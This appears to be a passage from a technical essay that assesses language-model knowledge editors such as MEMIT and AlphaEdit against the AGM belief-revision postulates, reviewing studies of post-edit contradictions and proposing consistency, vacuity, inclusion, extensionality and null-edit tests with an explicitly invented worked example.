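An unfinished negated sentence has no single right answer, as Liu, Xu and colleagues acknowledge. If Darrieux's mother tongue is English, then "is not French" and "is not Spanish" are both correct. Only "English" is definitely wrong, so a high score is evidence of a fault, while a low one shows only that the model wrote something else. A model might also continue "Mira does not work in" with "Turin itself but in a suburb", which a scorer who reads only the first word would misinterpret. Negated edits have the same problem. A model that completes "is not" with "Spanish" may also accept that the language is not English, so it has not necessarily violated the success postulate.

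The study also lacks results for the unedited models, which may handle negation badly even before editing. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six unedited models on 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". For each prompt, it checked whether the model preferred the right answer to the wrong one, so guessing would score about 50%.

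| Model | Prompts without negation | Negated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% |

Negation shifted the models' preference in the right direction on more than 95% of pairs, though often not far enough to change the answer. Zhou and colleagues traced many of the errors to attention in the later layers, which promotes words associated with the negated term. When they disabled that attention in Llama 3.1, its accuracy on negated prompts rose to 67.8%.

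The proper baseline for Liu, Xu and colleagues' result would be how often the unedited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French". If it did so 69% of the time, MEMIT would only have transferred an existing fault from one object to another. Hase and colleagues' coherence measurements also suggest that the fault predates the edit, since the gap between a sentence and its negation hardly changed with the edit. But their model was tiny, and Zhou and colleagues' questions were about categories, not individual people. The word "not" also has some effect on the edited models, since on CounterFact it lowered MEMIT's rate of giving the target by 29 points.

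Poor reading of negated questions cannot explain what happened after negated edits, because the positive question contains no "not". Before the edit, the model would seldom have answered "English" when asked for Darrieux's mother tongue. After MEMIT edits in the claim that it is not English, the model usually gives that answer. The failure occurs because these editors are built to make an object more likely after a prompt, and an edit in the form of subject, relation and object cannot express a negation. They therefore cannot carry out a revision by ¬p, which AGM treats like any other revision. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar limit. Editing negated facts into models with AlphaEdit slightly improved their ability to spot false claims in negated text, but did not solve the problem.

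### True or false?

A true-or-false question avoids both difficulties, since it has one right answer and needs no "not". Liu, Xu and colleagues joined each edit prompt to its target, for example "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English". They told the model to act as a strict fact-checker and reply with one word. These are the results for MEMIT:

| Dataset | Qwen2.5: gives the target | Qwen2.5: answers "true" | Llama 3: gives the target | Llama 3: answers "true" |
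|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 93.4% | 37.3% | 98.2% | 64.6% |
| ZsRE | 96.5% | 48.8% | 95.4% | 64.4% |
| MQuAKE | 69.9% | 14.9% | 96.7% | 32.8% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 58.0% | 13.6% | 77.5% | 60.9% |

A model accepts both p and ¬p if it completes the sentence with "English" and then labels the completed sentence false, as the filtered model does in the Mira example.

Liu, Xu and colleagues selected questions in a way that makes the accuracy look somewhat worse than it was. They left out statements the model called true both before and after the edit, which are passes, but kept those it called true before and false afterwards, which are failures. A fairer rule would drop every statement the unedited model called true. Because of these omissions, the efficacy and accuracy figures cover different sets of edits, so we cannot calculate how many edits produced a contradiction.

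Telling the model to act as a fact-checker also gives it a persona, and the edit may not affect how the model answers in that persona. To rule this out, a tester could ask for the mother tongue under the same instruction.

Another weakness of the test is that "true" is always the right answer. After edits with EMMET, Qwen2.5 gave the target on only 38.2% of MQuAKE questions but called 74.1% of the statements true. It may have accepted the new facts without being able to produce them, or started calling most things true. The old fact would make a good control, because a model that also calls "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is French" true has learned little from the edit.

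### Models that take back their answers

Contradictions also appear within a single reply. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test for these in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, citing Liu, Xu and colleagues. After an edit that changed the origin of cricket from England to Australia, one model wrote that cricket was created in Australia, and then that it was actually created in England. Their self-refutation rate is the share of edits for which a model asserts the new fact, then explicitly denies it and does not return to it. They count only edits whose new fact the model gives when asked directly. Another language model judges the replies.

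They used two kinds of question. One asks for the fact and tells the model to think step by step. The other offers the old and new answers as options and tells the model to describe the subject as well, which brings up whatever else it knows. An edit counts as self-refuting if any reply to either kind of question is. On false facts from MQuAKE, in cases that link two facts, the rates were:

| Editor | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
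|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 24.2% | 29.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 29.4% | 30.8% |
| AdaLoRA | 47.3% | 29.2% |
| WISE | 19.3% | 74.5% |
| CODE | 6.5% | 5.8% |

AdaLoRA trains a small set of extra weights, and CODE is Li and colleagues' own editor.

For comparison, Li and colleagues took unedited models and forced their replies to begin with "The answer is" and the new object. Qwen2.5 then contradicted this opening in 95.6% of cases. They take this to show that inserting an isolated fact is flawed however well an editor does it. A simpler reading is that the new fact was never added to the unedited model, so it was right to correct the forced opening. The experiment is still useful as a control, because it shows how a model behaves when only its first words change. After MEMIT's edits, Qwen2.5 contradicted itself less than a third as often, so the edits must do more than change the first words.

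When Li and colleagues added an invented news story explaining how the new fact came about, the rate for the forced replies fell from 95.6% to 6.6%. CODE trains a model to reason without the story as it would with the story in its prompt. When they left the stories out of CODE's training, the rate on Qwen2.5 rose to 54.4%. A consistent agent cannot keep both the new fact and everything that contradicts it, but consistency does not determine what to give up, and a story does. For instance, the edited model explained that documents from the 1790s describe cricket in Australia before anyone codified it in England.

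False edits probably make the problem look worse than it would be in ordinary use. On a set of real changes, MEMIT's rate on Llama 3.1 was 6.3% and AlphaEdit's was 5.4%. The unedited Llama 3.1 answered 52.3% of the linked questions correctly, so part of the reason may be that the models had already learned many of these changes.

Gu and colleagues tested unedited and edited versions of Llama 3 on ZsRE questions, with the model's original answer and the new one as options. The unedited model chose the new answer 33.7% of the time. Models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit chose it only 41.9% and 37.3% of the time, although they wrote it unaided on 72.5% and 58.5% of questions. If only one answer can be right, many of these models must have accepted a fact in one format and rejected it in the other. With AlphaEdit, the two rates were nearly the same, at 79.4% for multiple choice and 78.0% for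 free writing. Yet Liu, Xu and colleagues found contradictions in Llama 3 after AlphaEdit edits when they used negated questions, so a method that passes one kind of test may still fail another.

*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) offers a possible cause. It describes a mask over the weights changed by ROME and MEMIT that reverses over 70% of edits it was not trained on, and concludes that these editors suppress the old fact without overwriting it. If so, a prompt that avoids the suppression could bring the old fact back. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that edits consistently make models less certain, and takes this as a sign of local conflicts that existing benchmarks miss. Uncertainty is weaker evidence of conflict than a contradiction is, because an agent can be unsure of a claim without believing both the claim and its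 negation.

### Contradictions before the edit

So far we have assumed that K is consistent, but real models contradict themselves before anyone edits them. For these models, the wording of the consistency postulate matters. A strict version, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's main article on belief revision, requires K*p to be consistent whenever p is, regardless of K. A lenient version, in the encyclopedia's supplement *AGM Postulates*, requires K*p to be consistent only when both K and p are. The two versions agree whenever K is consistent.

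If K is inconsistent, the strict version requires a single edit to repair every contradiction in it. AGM revision does this without an extra step because, by the Levi identity, it begins by removing ¬p, and a logically closed set that lacks even one sentence is consistent.

The repair is this easy only because AGM has just one inconsistent belief set, the whole language, and so cannot represent a local contradiction. A model that contradicts itself about Osman and a model that contradicts itself about cricket would have the same K, whatever else they differed on, and a given revision operation would have to turn both into the same K*p. Belief bases, which are lists of sentences, avoid this because two bases can contain different contradictions and still have the same consequences.

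The strict version is unworkable as a standard for editors. Suppose a model completes "Osman works in" with "Porto" but calls "Osman works in Porto" false. An edit about Mira would then violate consistency unless it also resolved this contradiction and every other one in the model. If the editor resolved this one by changing the answer "Porto", the usual locality score would count the change as damage.

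The lenient version has the opposite problem. Once a model contains a single contradiction, no edit to it can violate the postulate, even one that adds more contradictions. Every large language model probably contradicts itself somewhere, so every editor would pass.

A fair test should instead require that an edit add no new contradictions and leave none that involve the new fact. As before, B and B′ are the probe sentences that the model accepts before and after the edit. A set of sentences is minimally inconsistent if it is inconsistent but would become consistent if any one sentence were left out. The requirement is then:

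For every minimally inconsistent set M ⊆ B′, M ⊆ B and p ∉ M.

Without the word "minimally", adding p to an old contradiction about Osman would produce a new inconsistent set, and every edit would fail. The condition p ∉ M covers models that already accepted both p and ¬p. An editor that did nothing would add no contradiction to such a model, but a user who asked for p should not get a model that still denies it.

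Suppose again that the model contradicts itself about Osman before the Mira edit, and nowhere else. The three standards compare as follows:

| After the edit | Strict version | Lenient version | No new contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model accepts p and not ¬p, and still contradicts itself about Osman | Violated | Satisfied | Passed |
| The model accepts both p and ¬p | Violated | Satisfied | Failed |
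| The model accepts p and not ¬p, and no longer contradicts itself | Satisfied | Satisfied | Passed |

When K is consistent, the proposed test requires B′ to be consistent, as both versions of the postulate imply for the probe set.

Under this test, researchers have to question the unedited model too. The conflict rate of Luo and colleagues counts contradictions after an edit, including those that were already there, which the editor did not cause. If the probe set contains only questions that the unedited model answers consistently, any contradiction after the edit is new. If the results of Zhou and colleagues carried over to facts about people, a tester would have to discard about half of the questions with "not". The tester would probably discard fewer true-or-false questions.

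The test also has to avoid the lottery problem, which it can do by using small sets of sentences. If a coherent agent accepts only sentences with a credence of at least t, any n of them are all true with probability at least 1 − n(1 − t), so they can be inconsistent only if n is at least 1/(1 − t). With a threshold of 0.95, an inconsistent set must contain at least 20 sentences. If a model with that threshold accepts that Mira works in Turin, that she works in Lyon and that nobody works in two cities, the lottery problem cannot explain the inconsistency.

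## Which tests would the postulates add?

*AGM-Bench*, a benchmark built on the AGM postulates and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tests how language models revise beliefs given in a prompt. It does not test what an editor does to a model. It uses 2,400 synthetic reasoning scenarios of controlled logical complexity, in which new information may contradict earlier premises. The scenarios cover success, consistency, inclusion, vacuity, extensionality and a condition called "preservation", along with Darwiche and Pearl's rules for series of revisions.

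All seven models satisfied success and consistency at high rates but systematically violated inclusion and preservation. Over a series of revisions, they kept retracted information and dropped beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. Models trained to reason before answering, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better on single revisions than on series of them, where their performance fell faster than that of ordinary chat models. Both date from early 2025, so newer models may do better.

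These six conditions are AGM's basic six, except that preservation replaces closure. *AGM-Bench* describes inclusion as minimal change and preservation as the stability of unrelated beliefs. In AGM, however, inclusion does not require minimal change. A model that drops unrelated beliefs when new information contradicts its existing ones may violate Parikh's criterion without violating any AGM postulate.

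Two related benchmarks also test models through prompts. In *ReviseQA*, Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona add and remove facts and rules over several turns, and report that models often fail to stay consistent. *DeltaLogic* makes one small change to a set of premises and checks whether the model changes its conclusion when it should. On 30 episodes, the small model Qwen3-1.7B was right 20 times before the change and 14 times after it. It kept its old conclusion in 60% of the cases where it should have changed it.

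We can learn little about editors from any of this. In a prompted scenario, the model does the revising and the premises serve as K, so the tester can work out K+p exactly. An editor is a separate algorithm that changes the model from outside. A model that reasons perfectly about premises may still place Osman in Turin after a bad edit about Mira, and a good edit may do no damage to a model that reasons poorly. The retracted premise may also remain in the prompt, which could explain some of the failures to give it up.

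In experiments, models behave differently when they are taught the same things by fine-tuning and by prompting. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models drew the conclusions of simple syllogisms somewhat better than chance, while models with the premises in their prompt did much better. But Slocum and colleagues found that prompted beliefs gave way under pressure that fine-tuned beliefs withstood. We therefore need separate tests for editors. The tests proposed below are derived from the postulates.

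### The probe set and the acceptance rule

The tests compare B and B′, the sentences in the probe set Q that a model accepts before and after an edit. They need an acceptance rule that allows a sentence to be neither accepted nor rejected. A simple rule is to ask the model to label each sentence "true", "false" or "cannot tell". "True" counts as accepting the sentence, and "cannot tell" counts as neither accepting nor rejecting it.

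Some replies will depend on the order of the three options in the prompt. The tester can try all six orders on the unedited model and keep only the sentences that get the same reply every time. The tester should also restore the original weights before each new edit, because the postulates below concern a single revision.

A probe set full of stable beliefs would probably hide damage. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, define a belief's stability as the share of other sentences, among those the model does not reject, on which the belief can be conditioned without falling below the model's threshold for belief. They estimated stability for 12 models from the models' internal activations. Beliefs about which country a city is in had a typical stability of 0.88, compared with 0.71 for the medical uses of drugs and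 0.74 for the meanings of words. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs moved more under repeated challenges from a user than more stable beliefs that the model held equally strongly. It would be sensible to include drugs and definitions in Q as well as cities, although the study tested challenges in conversation rather than edits.

### Extensionality: two edits with one meaning

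Let q be a sentence equivalent to p, such as its translation. The tester edits two copies of the model with p and two with q, using a different random seed each time. P₁ and P₂ are the sets of probe sentences that the first two copies accept, and R₁ and R₂ are the sets for the copies edited with the rewording. The distance between two sets is the share of Q on which they disagree:

d(X, Y) = |X △ Y| / |Q|

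Here X △ Y contains the sentences that are in exactly one of the two sets. The score is the average distance between copies with different wordings, less the average distance between copies with the same wording:

Extensionality difference = mean of d(Pᵢ, Rⱼ) over all four pairs − ½ [d(P₁, P₂) + d(R₁, R₂)]

The subtraction removes the effect of chance. Suppose that a model accepts a sentence with probability α after an edit with p and β after an edit with q. One copy edited with p and one edited with q disagree about the sentence with probability α(1 − β) + β(1 − α). Two copies edited with p disagree with probability 2α(1 − α), and two edited with q with probability 2β(1 − β). Subtracting the average of these two same-wording probabilities from the different-wording probability leaves (α − β)², which is zero exactly when the wording makes no difference.

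Repeating only the edit with p would take fewer edits but could miss an effect of wording. If α is 0.5, two copies edited with p disagree half the time, and so do a copy edited with p and a copy edited with q, whatever β is. The difference between these two rates would be zero even if every edit with q made the model accept the sentence.

An editor that ignores most of the edit sentence would also score well. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that editing with a sentence and editing with its negation often lead to the same answer. A small difference between two wordings may therefore only show that the editor uses little besides the subject and object. As a control, the tester should run the same comparison between p and ¬p, where the difference should be clearly above zero.

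An editor that does nothing passes too, since K*p and K*q are then both K. To exclude such cases, the tester should drop a fact only if both wordings fail to make the model accept it. Dropping every failed edit would also remove some of the clearest violations, in which one wording works and the other fails.

### Vacuity and inclusion: edits on which the model has no view

If the model has no view about p, an edit with p is compatible, and inclusion and vacuity together require K*p = K+p. One set of edits can therefore test both postulates. Let F be the probe sentences that follow from B and the new fact:

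F = Cn(B ∪ {p}) ∩ Q

F contains everything in B. Vacuity requires the edited model to accept all of F, and the simplest violation is to lose an old belief:

Beliefs lost = |B \ B′| / |B|

The tester should separately count the new consequences in F that the edited model fails to accept. These failures also violate vacuity, but portability already measures them on compatible edits.

An edit may stop a model from following the three-option instruction, which would make it seem to have lost beliefs that it still has. To check for this, the tester can retest each lost sentence with an open question, such as "Where does Osman work?", and remove it from the list of losses if the answer is still right.

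Inclusion sets the upper limit. The edited model should accept nothing in Q beyond F:

Unsupported gains = |B′ \ F| / |Q \ F|

This formula also counts gains supported by a belief outside Q. To find these, the tester asks the unedited model, for each gain r, to suppose that p and then say whether r is true. If it answers "true", the gain may be legitimate and should not count. A model might answer "true" on any supposition, so the tester should also try an irrelevant one, such as that Mira is left-handed.

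Editors designed to protect old knowledge need these tests as much as others do. AlphaEdit confines its weight changes to a "null space", meaning directions that should leave the layer's output unchanged for a sample of preserved facts. *BetaEdit* (2026) reports that the output changes anyway, that the change grows with each edit, and that it often exceeds MEMIT's. This happens because the preserved facts typically span every direction, so the only exact null space is zero and AlphaEdit has to use an approximate one. A small change in a layer's output need not alter any belief, and only testing the model on sentences can show whether it did.

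### Consistency: four questions about one fact

The consistency test works best on conflicting edits, because there the old object can return. Let p be "Osman works in Turin" and o be the old belief "Osman works in Porto". After the edit, the tester puts four questions to the model:

- an open question, "Where does Osman work?"
- whether p is true
- whether ¬p, "Osman does not work in Turin", is true
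- whether o is true

For this test, the model counts as accepting a sentence if any of its replies commits it to that sentence. The tester should read the whole answer to the open question and record every city it asserts. The strict efficacy rule of *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* fails any answer containing both objects, so it would hide the contradiction here.

Let u be the rule that a person works in one city, and let T = {p, ¬p, o, u}. The score for an edit is the number of contradictions in T:

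New contradictions = number of minimally inconsistent sets M ⊆ B′ ∩ T

Only two contradictions are possible, {p, ¬p} and {p, o, u}. Both contain the new fact, so the model should have neither after the edit, even if it had them before. Over many edits, the tester reports the share of edits that leave at least one contradiction. A model that rejects u may accept both cities without contradicting itself, so the tester has to ask about u too.

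As a control, the tester asks the same questions about someone the edit did not concern, such as Ines, who works in Madrid, replacing Turin with another city. A model that answers "true" to every statement will give contradictory answers about her as well. The tester can then report how much more often the model's answers contradict each other for edited facts than for others.

### The null edit

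By inclusion and vacuity, inserting a fact that the model already accepts should not change its beliefs. If K is consistent and contains p, it does not contain ¬p, so the two postulates give K*p = K+p, and K+p = K because K already contains p. On the probe set, B′ should therefore equal B.

The null edit makes an excellent test because the right answer is known in advance for every sentence in Q:

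Null-edit change = |B △ B′| / |Q|

To prepare, the tester only has to check that the model accepts p, and does not have to work out any consequences or find facts that the model neither accepts nor rejects. The model should give the fact in answer to an open question, classify p as true and classify ¬p as false. If it accepts the fact in one format and rejects it in another, the edit is not a null edit.

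It is far from obvious that present editors would pass. Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, give the weight change that ROME makes as

Δ = (v − Wk) · kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The vector k represents the subject, W is the layer's current weight matrix, Wk is its current output for that subject, v is the target output, and C summarizes the facts to preserve. The change is zero only if v = Wk. But ROME finds v by adjusting it until the requested object becomes very probable, and that probability can usually still rise even when the object is already the top answer. If the model gives "Porto" a probability of 0.6, the editor will probably alter the weights to raise it. MEMIT's formula contains the same kind of difference and has the same problem.

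An editor could pass this test by first checking whether the model already accepts the fact and making no change if it does. This would be legitimate, because it is what AGM requires. Such an editor could not strengthen a weakly held belief, which a developer might want, but AGM has no operation for that because it has no degrees of belief.

Null edits would also test whether editors that are good at making changes do worse when no change is needed, which a benchmark containing only changes would not detect. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, found that this was often true of models revising beliefs from a prompt, after testing about 30 of them. Some of the data for testing editors already exists. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) found that many ZsRE edits were already true, and that scores differ depending on whether an edit repeats, corrects or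 adds a fact. Researchers could select the edits that repeat a fact and check what else changed.

### Two facts together or in turn

The supplementary postulates suggest a sixth, shorter test. Superexpansion and subexpansion together imply that if K*p does not contain ¬q, then K*(p∧q) = (K*p)+q. Under the same condition, inclusion and vacuity give (K*p)*q = (K*p)+q. Putting these together:

If ¬q ∉ K*p, then K*(p∧q) = (K*p)*q

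Editing in p and q together should have the same result as editing in p and then q, provided that the model does not reject q after the first edit. The tester makes the joint edit twice and the successive edits twice, then compares the four resulting models using the formula for the extensionality difference, with the joint edits replacing that formula's p and the successive edits replacing its q.

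If p and q are jointly compatible with K, the test adds little, because inclusion and vacuity alone require both the sequential and the joint edit to produce K+(p∧q). The supplementary postulates add a further requirement only when p conflicts with K, for example when p moves Mira's workplace from Lyon to Turin and q adds that she plays the cello. The order of the edits then matters. If the tester adds the cello first, the model's belief set still places Mira's work in Lyon, so the Turin edit conflicts with it, and AGM does not require the result to match that of the joint edit.

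Published comparisons suggest that many editors would fail. Yang and colleagues note that MEMIT computes the change for each fact in a batch separately and then combines the changes. It therefore ignores how one fact bears on another. Yoon and colleagues made 4,096 edits to Llama 3 in batches of different sizes. A single batch of 4,096 did worst on efficacy and paraphrase generalization, while larger batches did better on locality. These results are averages over thousands of facts that nobody screened for compatibility, so they show that batch size affects the outcome but not that the editors violate a postulate.

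*K-Edit* (2025) offers a likely cause. Its editor changes a fact and then adds related facts from a knowledge base. When it made both changes at once, accuracy on questions that chain several facts fell from 14.5 to 12.6 in one setting and from 17.0 to 12.7 in another. Suppose one edit makes Rishi Sunak prime minister and another concerns the prime minister's spouse. If the model still links the office to Boris Johnson when the editor computes the second edit, that edit may apply to Johnson's spouse. An AGM agent could not make this mistake because it would treat the two edits as a single piece of information.

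### A worked example with invented numbers

The counts in this example are invented. The probe set has 200 sentences. The unedited model accepts 120 of them, including "Turin is in Italy", "Osman works in Porto" and the one-city rule. The model accepts no sentence about where Mira works.

The first edit is p, "Mira works in Turin". F contains 126 sentences, namely the 120 old beliefs, p itself, and five consequences such as "Mira works in Italy" and "Mira does not work in Lyon". The other 74 sentences in Q do not follow. After the edit, the model accepts 122 sentences:

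- 114 of its 120 old beliefs
- p
- three of the five consequences
- four sentences that do not follow from B and p

For vacuity, the model has lost six beliefs. It still answers one correctly when asked an open question about each, which leaves five lost beliefs out of 120, or 4.2%. It has also failed to draw two of the five consequences.

Inclusion requires an explanation for each of the four gains. One of them, "Mira works near the Alps", does not count because the unedited model accepts it when told to suppose that Mira works in Turin, even though Q contains nothing about where the Alps are. The other three give a rate of 3/74, or 4.1%.

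For extensionality, the tester also edits two copies with the Italian sentence "Mira lavora a Torino". The two English copies differ on 4 sentences and the two Italian copies on 6, an average of 5. The four English-Italian pairs differ on 15, 17, 15 and 17 sentences, an average of 16. The difference is 16 − 5 = 11 sentences, or 5.5% of Q.

Comparing edits with p and ¬p shows how large that is. After a perfect edit with p, the model would accept p and its five consequences. After a perfect edit with ¬p, it would add only ¬p to its old beliefs, if ¬p is also in Q and nothing else in Q follows from it. The two models would disagree on seven sentences, so translating this edit changed more beliefs than reversing its meaning should have.

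To test consistency, the tester edits a fresh copy of the model to move Osman from Porto to Turin. The model answers "Turin" to the open question and calls all three statements true, so it accepts p, ¬p and o. It still accepts the one-city rule. That makes two contradictions, because p conflicts with ¬p and, under the rule, with o. The model answers the same questions about Ines correctly, so it does not call every statement true.

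For the null edit, the tester takes another copy and edits in "Osman works in Porto". The model loses three beliefs and gains two, a change of 5/200, or 2.5%.

| Test | Edit | Count after controls | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extensionality | Mira works in Turin, in English and Italian | 11 of 200 sentences | 5.5% |
| Vacuity | Mira works in Turin | 5 of 120 old beliefs lost | 4.2% |
| Inclusion | Mira works in Turin | 3 of 74 sentences gained | 4.1% |
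| Consistency | Osman works in Turin, not Porto | 2 of 2 possible contradictions | 100% of edits (one edit) |
| Null edit | Osman works in Porto | 5 of 200 sentences changed | 2.5% |

AGM requires zero in every row. The null edit also helps explain the vacuity score. It removed three of the model's beliefs even though it added no new information, so perhaps half of the losses after the Mira edit came from running the editor, regardless of the new fact.

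This editor could easily get a perfect score on a standard evaluation. The edited model states the new fact, and nothing in the example prevents it from doing so for every paraphrase. A benchmark that tested locality with ten sentences picked at random from the 120 old beliefs would have a 59% chance of missing all six that changed.

### Finding facts on which a model has no view

The tests of vacuity and inclusion depend on compatible edits, which are harder to find than they seem. Suppose a model has no information about Mira and assigns equal probability to 200 cities as her workplace. It should then give "Mira does not work in Turin" a probability of 0.995. Under a threshold of 0.95, the model accepts that sentence, so an edit saying that she works in Turin counts as conflicting. The same is true of the other 199 cities, which is the lottery problem again.

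One solution is to choose facts with few possible answers, such as whether Mira's office is on the north or the south bank of the river. A model with no information then gives each answer a probability of about one half, so neither passes any reasonable threshold for belief. The other solution is to include "cannot tell" as an answer, as in the three-option rule, and to count that choice as having no belief either way. This works only if the model chooses "cannot tell" when it has no information, which not every model does.

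Researchers have also looked for ignorance inside the model. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, trained a probe on the internal activations of 16 models to sort statements into true, false and neither. They found a distinct signal for the third class. Their formal definition of "neither" uses thresholds on the support for a statement and for its negation, so it faces the lottery problem if we read support as probability. The probe avoids this by learning from labelled examples. Dies and colleagues use the same probe and treat a statement as believed, disbelieved or suspended according to which class scores highest. A statement can therefore count as a belief with a score barely above one third, so a tester should require a higher score.

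The examples of "neither" are mostly useful as raw material. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wrote 876 affirmative statements about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and as many negated ones. An editing test would work better with an invented city and a real country, because little follows from placing Staakess in Marbate. If an edit places Staakess in Portugal, the model should conclude that it is in Europe.

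Only invented names are safe for tests that use unreal places, because a model may well have beliefs about a city from well-known fiction. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) separates invented names from names in well-known fiction, which probably appeared in the training data. It filtered its invented names in several stages to keep them from resembling real ones.

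A probe trained on invented names may partly detect strange spelling instead of a lack of opinion. Editors that attach a fact to the subject's name may also behave differently with a name the model has never seen. A good test would therefore also include ordinary names and recent events. Slocum and colleagues used events that happened after the training data ended, and the unedited model declined to answer open questions about them half the time. A tester could keep only the events on which the model declined, because it gave answers about the rest that an edit might conflict with.

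### Working out what follows

To compute F, the tester needs to know what follows from 120 or more beliefs and a new fact. Nobody can work this out reliably by reading the sentences, and the answer depends on which rules count as part of the meaning of "works in" or "capital of".

The safest course is to build Q from templates and write down the rules beforehand, so that a program can compute F. In an artificial world, it can do so exactly. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) trains models on synthetic data with known rules of inference. Even edits that corrected these models' errors lowered their accuracy on both related and unrelated facts. However, small models trained on artificial data may respond to edits differently from large ones trained on ordinary text.

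Asking the unedited model what follows takes less effort, and it picks up beliefs that the tester did not think of. But it can mistake the unedited model's poor reasoning for a fault in the edit, because a legitimate gain of r will look unsupported if the model could not reason from p to r before the edit. It is best used as suggested for inclusion, to accept gains as legitimate but not to count them as errors.

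A probe on the model's activations might give the answer instead. Dies and colleagues estimate how strongly a model believes P given x by applying a probe to the sentence "Given x, P." Their main estimate would not work for new consequences, because in a coherent model it can never exceed the probability of P by itself. Before the edit, a model with no view about Mira gives "Mira works in Italy" a low probability, so the estimate would also be low, even though the sentence follows from p. Their second estimate, which leaves out the cases where the conditional is neither true nor false, would be more suitable.

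The null edit and extensionality tests avoid the problem because they only compare sets of accepted sentences. The consistency test needs one rule. Disputes about consequences affect only inclusion and the part of vacuity that concerns new beliefs.

### Cost

For each fact, the extensionality test needs six edited copies, two each for p, q and ¬p. Vacuity and inclusion can reuse one of the copies edited with p. The null edit and the consistency test need one copy each, bringing the total to eight copies. Seven of these and the unedited model must each answer all 200 questions, which makes 1,600 short replies per fact, plus a few dozen for the controls.

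The number of facts depends on how rare a violation the tester wants to detect. If an editor violates a postulate on 1% of edits, the tester needs about 300 edits for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. That means 2,400 edited copies and roughly half a million short replies, which is manageable for a model with 8 billion parameters and an editor as fast as ROME or MEMIT.

The full set of tests is less practical with slower editing methods. The synthetic document finetuning that Slocum and colleagues used takes 80,000 documents for each fact, including the ordinary web pages mixed in. Eight copies would take 640,000 documents, and 300 facts would take 192 million. A tester using this method could run the full set on perhaps a handful of facts and only the null edit on a larger number. The null edit needs just one copy per fact, and any change it reveals in a stable belief is hard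 to dismiss.
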